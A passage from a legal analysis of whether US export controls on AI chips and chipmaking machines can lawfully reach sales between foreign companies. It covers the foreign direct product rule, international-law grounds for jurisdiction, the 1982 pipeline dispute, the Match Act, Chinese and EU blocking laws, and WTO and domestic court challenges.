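The result also depends on the date. Before January 2025 the destination test was narrower, and the servers would probably have been outside the advanced computing rule because Malaysia was not a listed destination and the operator had no Chinese parent. From January 2025 they were subject to the EAR, whether or not they needed a licence.

### How the rule grew from 1959 to 2024

The foreign direct product rule is much older than AI chips. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, dates the first version to 1959. This national security rule, which took its present form in 1996, covers a narrow set of goods. The foreign manufacturer must have used American technology so sensitive that its recipient had to promise in writing not to re-export it to certain countries. The product must also be subject to export controls for national security reasons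 and be going to one of the countries the rule names.

The Reagan administration widened the rule in June 1982 as part of an attempt to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline. It withdrew the change that November, after the European Community protested that the controls violated its members' sovereignty.

The modern expansion began with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but the listing restricted only items subject to the EAR. A foreign factory could still use American equipment to make chips to Huawei's designs. In 2020 BIS wrote a rule covering certain foreign-made items that Huawei had developed or produced. That August it widened the rule to cover foreign items that would go into Huawei's products, and any transaction in which Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the user. This was the first such rule aimed at a particular company.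 According to Voetelink, BIS believed the rule could cover even basic commercial goods.

After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS added rules for a wide range of foreign-made goods bound for Russia and Belarus. It exempted allies that had adopted similar controls. BIS later added a rule on Iran in response to Iran supplying drones to Russia.

In October 2022, BIS began using computing power as a basis for extending American jurisdiction. The advanced computing rule covered foreign-made chips above certain performance limits, and computers containing them, when they were bound for China. A companion rule covered goods for supercomputers in China, whether or not the goods were AI chips. BIS also created another company-based rule for 28 Chinese organisations. A year later, it extended the advanced computing rule to more countries and added the headquarters test, so that a Chinese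 company could not avoid the rule by taking delivery elsewhere.

The two rules of December 2024 apply to the machines that make advanced chips. One covers machines bound for China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and the other covers machines for certain companies on the Entity List. Both include foreign machines that contain a chip made with American tools, even if the machine's manufacturer used no American technology itself. BIS presumes that any chip was made with American tools, so the rules are likely to cover every machine on the list that contains a chip.

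BIS limited this broad test by exempting most shipments from a list of partner countries, which belong to multilateral export control arrangements and have their own legal authority to control the machines. BIS also offered an exemption from the destination-based rule for shipments from other countries that adopted equivalent controls, provided the company shipping the machine did not have its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country.

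### What Congress authorised

A company challenging these rules in an American court could first invoke the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which courts assume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors had bought the bank's shares in Australia and sued in New York over alleged fraud involving its Florida mortgage business. The Supreme Court held that the main American securities fraud provision did not cover their purchases because Congress had not clearly indicated that it applied to foreign transactions.

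In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court told judges in such cases to ask first whether the statute clearly applies abroad and, if it does not, whether the conduct that Congress was concerned with took place in the United States. The European Community had accused the tobacco company of taking part in a worldwide money-laundering scheme. The Court held that the racketeering statute could apply to crimes abroad if the laws defining those crimes did so, but that private plaintiffs had to show an injury within the United States. Some provisions of a statute may therefore apply abroad while others do not.

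ECRA gives the clear indication of reach abroad that was missing in *Morrison*. Section 4812 of title 50 requires the President to control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items subject to American jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". Re-exports and in-country transfers take place abroad by definition, so those terms would have almost no effect if ECRA applied only inside the United States. ECRA's penalties apply to breaches of the controls, so under the reasoning in *RJR Nabisco* they should extend as far as the controls do.

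Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, bases BIS's authority abroad on section 4817(b), which also mentions re-exports and in-country transfers. That section concerns technologies the government has identified as emerging or foundational, so the general instruction in section 4812 is a firmer basis for the chip rules.

The statute is less clear about chips made abroad, because it does not define "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". A Taiwanese manufacturer could argue that its chips are not such items, even if ECRA covers the re-export of American-made chips. The government can reply that the foreign direct product rule had existed for almost sixty years when Congress passed ECRA in 2018, and that Congress kept the existing regulations in force. But the rule was much narrower then than it is now. Since *Loper Bright*, courts also interpret unclear statutes themselves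 instead of deferring to the agency. Where the wording leaves a choice, they prefer an interpretation that does not put the United States in breach of international law.

Cremean nevertheless expects courts to uphold export controls, because they are reluctant to overrule national security decisions. She discusses a suit by FedEx, which the government had fined for carrying restricted goods. FedEx argued that the rules forced it to police the contents of an almost unlimited number of packages. A federal court dismissed the case in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. When Cremean wrote, she knew of no other challenge to ECRA's application. The decision is weak evidence about the foreign direct product rule, because FedEx is an American company and the dispute concerned its responsibility for its customers' parcels.

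### The grounds in international law

Even if Congress authorised the rules, other states can object that the United States has no genuine connection with a sale between two foreign companies. Voetelink, who teaches at the Netherlands Defence Academy, calls the connection in these rules "the thinnest nexus with the US imaginable". He still concludes, after considering the grounds that international law recognises, that it can be enough.

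Territory is the most common ground for jurisdiction. It allows a state to regulate conduct that begins abroad if an essential part takes place at home. The chips in the Malaysian shipment may have been designed in California, but they were not sold or delivered there.

Under the nationality principle, the United States can regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere, so it can restrict what the American chip designer sells in Asia. The principle does not let it regulate the Taiwanese manufacturer or the Malaysian operator. American rules sometimes treat a foreign subsidiary as American because its owner is, but other states do not generally accept this. The principle does not cover the chip itself either, because a chip has no nationality in international law.

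The effects doctrine, which American courts developed in competition cases from 1945, lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable economic effect at home. The doctrine remains controversial but has gained acceptance. In *Gencor* (1999), a European court used similar reasoning to uphold the European Union's control over a merger abroad. The doctrine fits AI chips less well, because the United States fears mainly military effects, and a single delivery to Malaysia would contribute to those only after many further steps.

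The protective principle offers the strongest ground. It allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that threatens its security or another vital interest, whoever is responsible. Common examples are espionage, counterfeiting the state's currency and conspiring to evade its immigration laws. The country where people do these things may have no reason to forbid them, since the harm falls elsewhere. A Chinese developer's use of chips in Malaysia may not harm Malaysia, even if it endangers the United States.

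BIS bases its account of the danger on China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. If the policy works as BIS describes, chips sold to a civilian AI company can strengthen the armed forces. China wants a world-class military by 2049, and BIS expects advanced chips to help it develop autonomous weapons, improve weapons design and analyse intelligence faster. BIS also fears that large AI models could make it easier for people without expert knowledge to develop weapons of mass destruction.

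Voetelink accepts that national security can justify the foreign direct product rules in principle. He finds the case clearest for products made with sensitive military or satellite technology. He also accepts it for Huawei, because the United States feared that hidden access points in the company's equipment would let the Chinese government read confidential American communications, a form of espionage. Developing AI is much further from the traditional examples of the protective principle, and he calls it "a big step" to use the principle against it. But given AI's possible military uses, he thinks it conceivable that the United States feels compelled to act.

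Voetelink finds the United States' explanations for extending its export controls abroad too general, particularly for Russia, Belarus and Iran, and in his conclusion he adds the 2022 rules on China to the difficult cases. International law has no complete list of vital interests, so a government that defines its security too broadly could abuse the principle. He therefore wants the United States to show why each extension is necessary, especially when it covers ordinary goods or conduct that is not an obvious threat. He thinks a better justification would persuade other states more than exemptions for selected allies, and he warns against mistaking other states' silence for acceptance.

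BIS's stated reasons remain open to this criticism because they include Chinese surveillance and human rights abuses as well as military threats. ECRA allows controls for such foreign policy reasons, but the protective principle does not obviously cover them, because repression in China does not in itself threaten American security. Voetelink notes that the United States made a similar mistake in 1982, when it defended the pipeline controls on foreign policy grounds and gave the Europeans a solid argument against them.

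The advanced computing rule has also expanded since he wrote, from chips bound for China in early 2023 to chips bound anywhere now. Defenders can answer that being subject to the EAR restricts a company very little unless it needs a licence, and that worldwide coverage lets BIS keep control of a chip that somebody later diverts. If so, the United States has to justify each licence requirement separately. It has a stronger case for requiring a licence for a data centre that will serve a Chinese developer than for one that will serve only a Malaysian bank.

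### American technology on American terms

Another defence is that the rules work like conditions for entering a market. The United States can refuse to let its companies sell chipmaking tools abroad, so on this argument it can also take the milder step of allowing the sale if the buyer follows American rules about what it makes with the tools. A foreign factory that buys the tools accepts those conditions, much as a foreign car manufacturer accepts American safety standards when it sells cars in the United States.

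This comparison fits the original national security rule, which covers technology whose foreign recipient had to promise not to re-export it to certain countries. It fits the advanced computing rule less well, because that rule does not depend on such a promise. A Taiwanese manufacturer may have bought its equipment before BIS wrote the rule in 2022, and the Malaysian operator may never have bought American technology at all.

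The argument is stronger when a factory keeps needing American software. In December 2024, BIS clarified that a software licence key, which lets a customer use a program or machine, needs the same permission as the product it unlocks, even if the key only renews an existing licence. If BIS restricts a customer after the original sale, the restriction applies to any keys the customer receives later. The United States can therefore attach new conditions to continuing supply, even if the customer bought the product under older ones.

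A company can refuse those conditions only if it can manage without American technology, which few makers of advanced chips can do today. That could change if the conditions become too burdensome. Cremean warns that companies in allied countries may choose foreign products with fewer restrictions. The United States would then lose sales, as well as jurisdiction over whatever those companies made without American technology.

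## The view that such reach violates other states' sovereignty

Opponents of the American claim say the United States never had this jurisdiction. When a Taiwanese manufacturer sells servers to a Malaysian company, they argue, Taiwan and Malaysia may regulate the sale. The United States may ask both governments for help, or stop selling chipmaking tools to the manufacturer, but it may not make law for a foreign buyer and a foreign seller who are both abroad.

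The objection starts from the premise that goods have no nationality. Using a German machine tool does not put a Brazilian factory's products under German law. If it did, the Netherlands and Japan would have much the same claim to regulate a Taiwanese chip as the United States has, because Dutch and Japanese machines also helped make it.

Opponents also argue that buying American technology does not oblige a foreign company to obey American law. If the company breaks a promise to its American supplier, the supplier can sue for breach of contract. But a fine or a prison sentence, in their view, punishes disobedience to a government whose authority the company's own country never accepted.

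Opponents accept that states must protect themselves, but fear that an unlimited claim of national security would justify any rule, since even steel, grain and programmers help an army. If each government alone decides what threatens it, and may then forbid sales between foreigners, other governments can use the same power against American companies. In October 2025 China claimed the power to stop a Japanese company from selling certain magnets to an American arms manufacturer.

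### The Siberian pipeline dispute

The main precedent dates from 1982, when the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted US exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

In June 1982 President Reagan extended US restrictions on exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. They now covered foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign companies that made such equipment with licensed American technology. These companies had to stop deliveries even under contracts they had already signed.

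The European Community sent Washington its legal comments on 12 August. It argued that a company has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office, whoever owns its shares. It also said that goods and technology have no nationality, and that no known rule of international law let a state control people abroad through the objects they held. The Community denied that European exports to the Soviet Union had direct, foreseeable and substantial effects in the United States.

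Some European companies had promised in their licence agreements to follow American export law. The Community objected to this too, saying that governments should not use private contracts as instruments of foreign policy. That objection is relevant to the modern argument that foreign factories accept American conditions when they buy American tools.

European governments also ordered companies to disobey the American rules. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid four companies from complying. France ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. When the first three compressors left Le Havre in late August, the US Commerce Department cut Dresser-France off from American goods and technology.

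A Dutch court considered the American rules in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v. Sensor Nederland*. A French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones for delivery to the Soviet Union. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help prospectors find oil and gas. The seller, Sensor, was a Dutch company with an American parent in Houston. Sensor told the buyer that the American embargo prevented delivery, and the buyer sued.

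The District Court in The Hague decided the case on 17 September 1982, in summary proceedings. It found that Dutch law governed the contract, and then asked whether international law required or allowed it to give effect to the embargo as well. It rejected each ground for American jurisdiction:

- Sensor was Dutch, because its owners had set it up under Dutch law and ran it from the Netherlands. A 1956 treaty between the two countries supported this conclusion.
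- The protective principle covered threats to a state's security or financial credit, but not its foreign policy in general.
- A non-American company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union did not have the direct effects inside the United States that the effects doctrine required.

The court ordered Sensor to deliver, with a daily penalty for delay. It added that the result might have been different if an American had set up a foreign company to evade the embargo.

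Reagan lifted the pipeline restrictions on 13 November 1982 without conceding that they had been unlawful. He presented the decision as part of an understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet Union, but France denied that it had joined any such agreement.

The dispute shows that close allies once rejected American jurisdiction based on the origin of technology, and that the United States could not keep the rules in place when they resisted together. It proves less about whether the chip controls are legal, because *Sensor* mainly concerned a subsidiary's American ownership, while the foreign direct product rule depends on how the goods were made. The ruling also came from a trial court and did not bind other countries.

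More importantly, the Dutch court left room for claims based on a real security threat. The United States had imposed the pipeline restrictions under its foreign policy powers, in response to events in Poland, whereas it bases the chip controls mainly on the chips' military use. A court that followed *Sensor* today would therefore have to decide whether AI chips threaten American security directly enough to justify the controls, a question the Dutch court did not face.

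### The origin of technology as a ground for jurisdiction

In *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, the American law professor William Dodge (2023) revives the Community's argument and applies it to the chip rules. He accepts that the United States may restrict chips leaving its territory, deny American exports to companies on the Entity List, and forbid its own engineers to help Chinese chip factories, because those measures rest on territory or nationality. He argues that the direct product rules, also part of the October 2022 controls, rest on none of the recognised grounds for jurisdiction, including the protective principle.

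Dodge also doubts that the origin of technology is a genuine connection in itself, but does not call the rules plainly unlawful. Customary international law develops from what states do and accept as law. America's allies protested in 1982, but as of 2023 Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had not.

Defenders can answer that the danger to American security connects the United States to the sale, and that the use of American technology merely identifies which goods are covered. Voetelink's view that the protective principle might extend to AI supports them. But the principle traditionally concerns conduct "directed against" a state's security, and a Taiwanese manufacturer selling servers in Malaysia is trying to make a profit.

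The seller's profit motive does not settle the question, because states may punish people who forge their currency abroad even though counterfeiters also act for profit. But forgery damages a currency directly, while a server in Malaysia can damage American security only if somebody trains a model on it and somebody else puts the model to military use. The United States has to show that this chain of events is likely enough to justify controlling the sale.

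### Good faith and the Affiliates Rule

In *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, Teter accepts that a state may decide for itself what threatens its security if it does so in good faith. She criticizes the direct product rules for certain companies on the Entity List. These rules apply to almost anything made with the relevant American technology, so a European carmaker might need US permission to sell one of the companies a saloon car.

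In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million under these rules over drives it had sold to Huawei. Most customers could buy the drives without a licence, but Seagate had made them with equipment that was itself a product of controlled American technology. BIS claimed that Seagate therefore needed a licence to sell them to Huawei, but did not claim that the drives themselves were dangerous.

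Teter also criticizes the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in September 2025. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule would automatically extend export restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by parties on the Entity List or certain other lists. BIS would add up the shares of all listed owners. Without the rule, BIS generally has to name a separately incorporated subsidiary before the listing restrictions apply to it.

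The rule could cover tens of thousands of companies. Teter points out that it would include a half British-owned company if fifty listed companies each held 1% of its shares, even though none of them controlled it. It would not include a company in which one listed owner held 49% and small investors held the rest, although that owner might well control it.

For AI chips, the Affiliates Rule would matter most for groups based outside China, because the chip controls already cover subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed, for example, is based in Singapore, so the rule would help BIS restrict sales to Megaspeed subsidiaries it has not named.

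The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule in November 2025 under a trade truce with China. In exchange, China suspended export restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

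Teter takes the bargain as a sign that the United States did not really consider the rule necessary for its security. The argument has some force, but missiles and fighter aircraft also require rare earths, so securing a supply can be a security interest too. Governments also trade one military advantage for another in arms control, and such trades don't prove that their fears were false.

The AI chip rule is easier to justify under Teter's standard than the company-based rules are. BIS has identified the chips as sensitive and defined them by performance, and Teter thinks controls of that kind would probably be given deference under international law. The government's treatment of the H200 is harder to defend, because a payment of 25% of a chip's value does not make it any safer to sell to a Chinese buyer. The government can answer that it approves only chips it considers an acceptable risk,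 but then it has to explain why the same chip is still risky enough to control in Malaysia.

### The self-determination argument

Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (*American Journal of International Law*), argues that a state needs more than a recognised ground for jurisdiction to apply its law abroad, because international law also gives every people the right to choose the laws that govern it. In his view, a state may apply its law to its own nationals abroad, and it may apply norms that the people of the other country have accepted, for example by joining a treaty against torture. Otherwise, imposing its law on foreigners in their own country is a form of domination.

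On this view, the protective principle alone cannot justify applying another state's chip rule in Malaysia. Defenders of the rule can say that Malaysia, like other states, has accepted the principle as part of customary law. Criddle would distinguish accepting that a state has jurisdiction from accepting the content of its laws. In his example, Russia could call foreign criticism of its army a threat to its security, but that would not entitle it to punish foreign journalists for criticism that is legal where they live.

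The distinction gives the United States a partial defence. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires all states to control exports that could help people build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A chip rule aimed narrowly at those weapons would have some basis in an obligation that Malaysia shares, but a rule meant to slow Chinese AI development in general would not.

Few governments follow Criddle's standard. Much of American competition law would violate it, and he also criticises the reach of European data protection law and Chinese security law. His argument is therefore stronger as a reason to change international law than as an account of what states now accept.

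In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Shivam Kumar, an Indian law student, similarly argues on behalf of developing countries that ranking countries for access to chips conflicts with the equality of states and the right to development, and that ranked countries have no forum to contest their rank. He was writing mainly about the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded, but his objection still applies in part to the list of countries for which every AI chip needs a licence. However, the United States may decide what leaves its own territory, and no country has a general right to buy American chips. The objection is stronger when the United States also stops third countries from selling chips.

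### The allies and the Match Act

America's allies have ended the silence that Dodge observed in 2023, at least on chipmaking machines. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or Match Act. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that the bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls on equipment for China. If they did not, the United States would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines. The bill would most affect Japan and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines.

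Under the proposed Match Act, the United States would dictate partner countries' controls, whereas the December 2024 equipment rules largely left those countries to impose their own.

Supporters of such reach argue that a ban on new sales alone leaves a large gap, because the machines China has already bought need regular maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Dutch and Japanese companies can still service advanced machines in Chinese factories, while American toolmakers may not.

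The Dutch government called the bill's foreign reach "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). EU trade ministers discussed the dispute with the US Trade Representative on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden support the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls were effective and there was no leakage.

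The Europeans also have commercial reasons to object. ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025 from China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Its finance chief estimated that a complete ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15%. European critics ask why ASML should lose Chinese customers while the United States allows some sales of AI chips to China.

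Because of these objections, the United States can no longer cite its allies' general silence as evidence that they accept direct product rules. But the objections do not show that the allies now reject the AI chip rules. Although the Dutch statement opposes foreign reach in general terms, the dispute is about machines made by European companies. Taiwan and South Korea, where factories make many of the chips and memory components, have not joined the objections.

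By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. The journalist Maggie Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the servicing ban so that companies could continue with American permission, but the bill still directed the government to impose controls abroad if talks with allies failed.

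### China's blocking rules and countermeasures

China protests against American jurisdiction and has also passed laws to resist it. In January 2021 its Ministry of Commerce issued rules against the "unjustified" application of foreign law outside the country that made it. They cover foreign measures that stop Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. An American law that stops a Chinese developer from renting chips from a Malaysian company fits this description well.

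The developer would have to report the problem to the ministry within 30 days. Officials would then consider whether the American measure violated international law and harmed China's interests. If so, the ministry could issue an order forbidding compliance. A Chinese company that needed to comply could apply for an exemption. If somebody obeyed the American rule despite the order, a Chinese company that lost money as a result could sue for compensation.

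The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 does not depend on such an order. Its Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out or help carry out a foreign state's discriminatory restrictions against Chinese citizens and organisations. Victims may sue in Chinese courts. The government can also freeze the assets of people involved in making or applying such restrictions, deny them visas and ban business with them. Regulations of March 2025 added detail, and a revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since March 2026, widened the government's powers to retaliate through trade.

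China then adopted a version of the American method. On 9 October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences to sell certain foreign-made magnets and other materials if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It also claimed control over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, even if they contained nothing from China. These rules resemble the American ones on content and direct products, although the 0.1% threshold is far lower than the American 10% or 25%. The ministry would review licence applications case by case if they were connected with advanced chips or with AI that had potential military uses.

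China suspended the October controls in November 2025 under the trade truce that also suspended the Affiliates Rule. The two governments have extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

The rare-earth controls weaken China's legal case. Beijing can hardly argue that the origin of technology never gives a state jurisdiction if its own controls rely on that origin. It could call the controls a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. But a countermeasure has to target the state responsible, and the Chinese rules applied to sales in most of the world. The controls fit better with the view that large economies are beginning to accept this kind of jurisdiction, at least when they exercise it themselves.

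China has also left some of its best arguments out of its diplomacy. Dodge examined a February 2023 report in which the Chinese Foreign Ministry attacked American "long-arm jurisdiction". The ministry complained about the Entity List, which he considers lawful, but did not mention the direct product rules. More recently, Chinese officials have denounced the Match Act as "technological terrorism", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

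### The EU blocking statute

The European Union adopted a blocking statute in 1996 to counter American sanctions on companies trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them recover losses that those laws cause. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the Union's.

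The statute does not cover the chip controls because its annex lists neither ECRA nor the EAR. The laws it lists mainly concern Cuba and Iran. The Commission could add others, but so far the Union has opposed the Match Act through diplomacy. China's ministry has more freedom because its 2021 rules have no fixed list and let officials decide case by case.

Experience with Iran suggests that listing the chip controls would have limited effect. After the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, the Commission updated the annex, but many large European companies left Iran because they valued the American market more.

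In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), a German telephone company ended its contracts with an Iranian bank without giving a reason. The EU's Court of Justice held that if the evidence suggested the company was obeying American sanctions, the company had to prove that it ended the contracts for another reason. But the German court hearing the case also had to consider whether restoring the contracts would cause the company disproportionate losses.

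The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 fits the Match Act better. It lets the Union respond with tariffs or other restrictions when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to force a policy choice on a member state. The bill's 150-day deadline for changing Dutch export law arguably does that. France's trade minister has said the EU would "have a response" if the bill harmed European companies, but the EU has not committed to using the instrument.

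### A company caught between two laws

Suppose the hypothetical Malaysian data-centre company signed a two-year contract with its Chinese customer in 2025, and BIS now requires a licence that the company cannot get. If it keeps serving the customer, it risks American fines and a place on the Entity List, which would make it hard to buy new servers or spare parts. If it stops, the customer can sue it in China under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

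The outcome depends largely on where the company has something to lose. A Chinese judgment is a serious threat to a company with Chinese assets or suppliers, but a modest one otherwise. Losing access to Nvidia would threaten the company's whole business, so most data-centre companies in that position would probably obey the United States, whatever they thought of its jurisdiction.

The customer might also sue in Malaysia for breach of contract. The judge would first look at the contract, since many suppliers reserve the right to stop if export law forbids performance. Without such a clause, the supplier would need to persuade the judge that a foreign government's prohibition excused it from performing, which Sensor failed to do in The Hague.

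An order from a company's own government may not protect it from US penalties. Dresser-France delivered its compressors because France required it to, and the Commerce Department still punished it. Companies therefore often prefer to seek an exemption quietly from one of the governments rather than get caught in a public dispute.

Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes chips but not AI chips, recently faced a version of this problem. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule covered Nexperia when it took effect on 29 September 2025. The next day, the Dutch government, citing management failures, issued an order that let it block important decisions at the company. China then stopped Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.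 The case shows how quickly an American ownership rule can draw other governments into a dispute over a company outside the United States.

### Challenging the rules at the World Trade Organization

In December 2022, China challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) by requesting consultations, the first stage of a dispute (DS615). It has not taken the case to a panel, which would give a ruling. Völkerrechtsblog noted in June 2026 that no panel had yet applied WTO rules to controls on AI chips.

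China mainly argues that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids bans and licensing restrictions on exports. The United States would rely on Article XXI, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The article applies only in certain circumstances, including when trade directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, or when a member acts in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

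The United States maintains that a WTO panel may not review a member's judgement of its own security. A panel rejected this position in 2019, in a dispute over Russian limits on the transit of Ukrainian goods. It held that panels could decide whether an emergency existed, and could check that a member had described its security interests in good faith and that its measures were plausibly connected to them. Russia met this undemanding standard because its relations with Ukraine had broken down and armed conflict had followed.

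In December 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no emergency of the required kind. The United States has a better defence for the chip controls, because it can point to China's policy of military-civil fusion and argue that the chips indirectly supply China's armed forces. The defence would be less persuasive for chips going to a purely civilian customer.

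Even a Chinese victory at the WTO would probably change little. The United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments to it. The appeal would keep the ruling from taking effect, as it did when the United States appealed its loss in the steel case.

A state that objects to US chip controls is even less likely to get relief from the International Court of Justice. The court can hear a complaint only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States ended its general acceptance in the 1980s, during a dispute with Nicaragua. The United States would have to consent to a case about chips, and it has no reason to.

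### Challenging the rules in American courts

Foreign governments cannot realistically sue over these rules in American courts, because the United States is immune from suit unless it consents. Congress has also barred private lawsuits based on the WTO agreements. A company affected by the rules can sue under American law, but ECRA largely rules out claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for such suits.

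ECRA also exempts most export control rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. BIS relied on this exemption when it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule without asking for comments. A company can still argue that BIS acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it.

Such a claim is very hard to win. The company has to show that BIS plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. A plausible alternative reading of ECRA is not enough. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared an *ultra vires* claim to a desperate long pass at the end of an American football game.

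The closest export control case is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company denied the allegations and argued that ECRA allowed listings for threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses. A federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing while the case continued, because ECRA also lets the government take "any other action" needed to carry out the statute.

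Teter thinks the court read those words too broadly. She points out that ECRA calls for limits on controls that the United States imposes alone, and covers only items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". In her view, Congress kept that jurisdiction within the limits set by international law. The argument is reasonable, but it would be easier to make in a court that could choose the best interpretation of the statute.

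A company could also argue that Congress violated the Constitution by giving BIS too much power without clear limits, but courts rarely strike down a statute on that ground. The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, which limits what a Malaysian company could claim.

A company can obtain ordinary judicial review if BIS fines it or withdraws its export privileges. A foreign seller could then argue that the direct product rule never applied to it. But it would first have to break the rule, risk criminal charges and lose American supplies while the case went on. Most companies settle, as Seagate did, so the courts have rarely had to decide how far the rule may lawfully reach.

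## The view that transit states should do the enforcing

Defenders and opponents of American jurisdiction over chips abroad agree that Malaysia may stop a shipment of them in Malaysia. On one view, enforcement abroad should always fall to the state where the chips are. That state would seize them under its own law, and the United States would share information and ask for help.

A transit state is a country that chips pass through, or are first delivered to, on the way to their final user. Malaysia and Singapore are the main examples. Taiwan is mainly a producer, but it has a similar problem with servers that buyers promised to keep on the island.

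Local enforcement has legal advantages. A Malaysian customs officer who seizes chips at Kuala Lumpur airport does not have to prove that the chips were made with American equipment. The owner can challenge the seizure in a Malaysian court. China would struggle to use its 2021 blocking rules against the seizure, because those rules concern laws that a country applies outside its own territory.

But a state can seize goods only under its own law. None of the three governments has an outright ban on supplying AI chips to Chinese developers, so their officials have relied on laws about weapons, fraud and forgery.

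### Free zones and freedom of transit

Customs law treats a free zone as outside the country for import duties and taxes. The Revised Kyoto Convention, a treaty on customs procedures, takes much the same approach. The zone is still subject to the country's criminal law and export controls, so officers can search there for goods that need a permit.

Goods in transit have more protection under Article V of the GATT, the agreement that China invoked against the chip controls at the WTO. Goods are in transit through a country if their journey begins and ends outside it, even if they are unloaded, stored or moved to another aircraft there. WTO members must let such goods through and may not discriminate by origin, destination or ownership. They also may not impose unnecessary delays or restrictions, unless the trader has failed to comply with customs law.

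A server flown from Taiwan to China through Kuala Lumpur could meet this definition. If Malaysia refused it a permit, the refusal might breach Article V unless an exception applied. When Malaysia notified the WTO of its export licensing for AI chips in July 2026, it cited the exceptions for protecting life or health and for protecting essential security interests (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026). It also cited Resolution 1540, the 2004 UN Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction, which requires states to control transit as well as exports.

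These grounds are strong if officials suspect that the chips will help somebody build such weapons. They are weaker for a shipment to an ordinary AI company, because Malaysia would have to explain how the shipment threatened Malaysia's security rather than America's. A smuggler could not bring the case, since only governments can complain to the WTO. A trader who lies on a customs form also loses some of Article V's protection.

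### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

Malaysia controls sensitive exports through the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the text the government put to Parliament, bars anyone from exporting, transhipping or bringing in transit a listed "strategic item" without a permit. Transhipping means unloading goods from one ship or aircraft and loading them onto another. The transit rule applies even if the goods never leave the aircraft, but exempts foreign ships and aircraft merely passing through Malaysia in accordance with international law.

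The bill let officers search vehicles, ships and aircraft, and recall any that had already left a Malaysian port. They could also seize goods without a warrant if waiting for one might put the evidence at risk. If no prosecution followed, the state would keep the goods after a month unless somebody filed a written claim. A claim would go to a court, which could order forfeiture only on proof of an offence. As in Operation Gatekeeper, the owner of smuggled chips would have to come forward to get them back.

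In the bill, Malaysia also claimed jurisdiction over offences committed abroad by people of any nationality, so the United States is not alone in claiming worldwide reach for its export controls.

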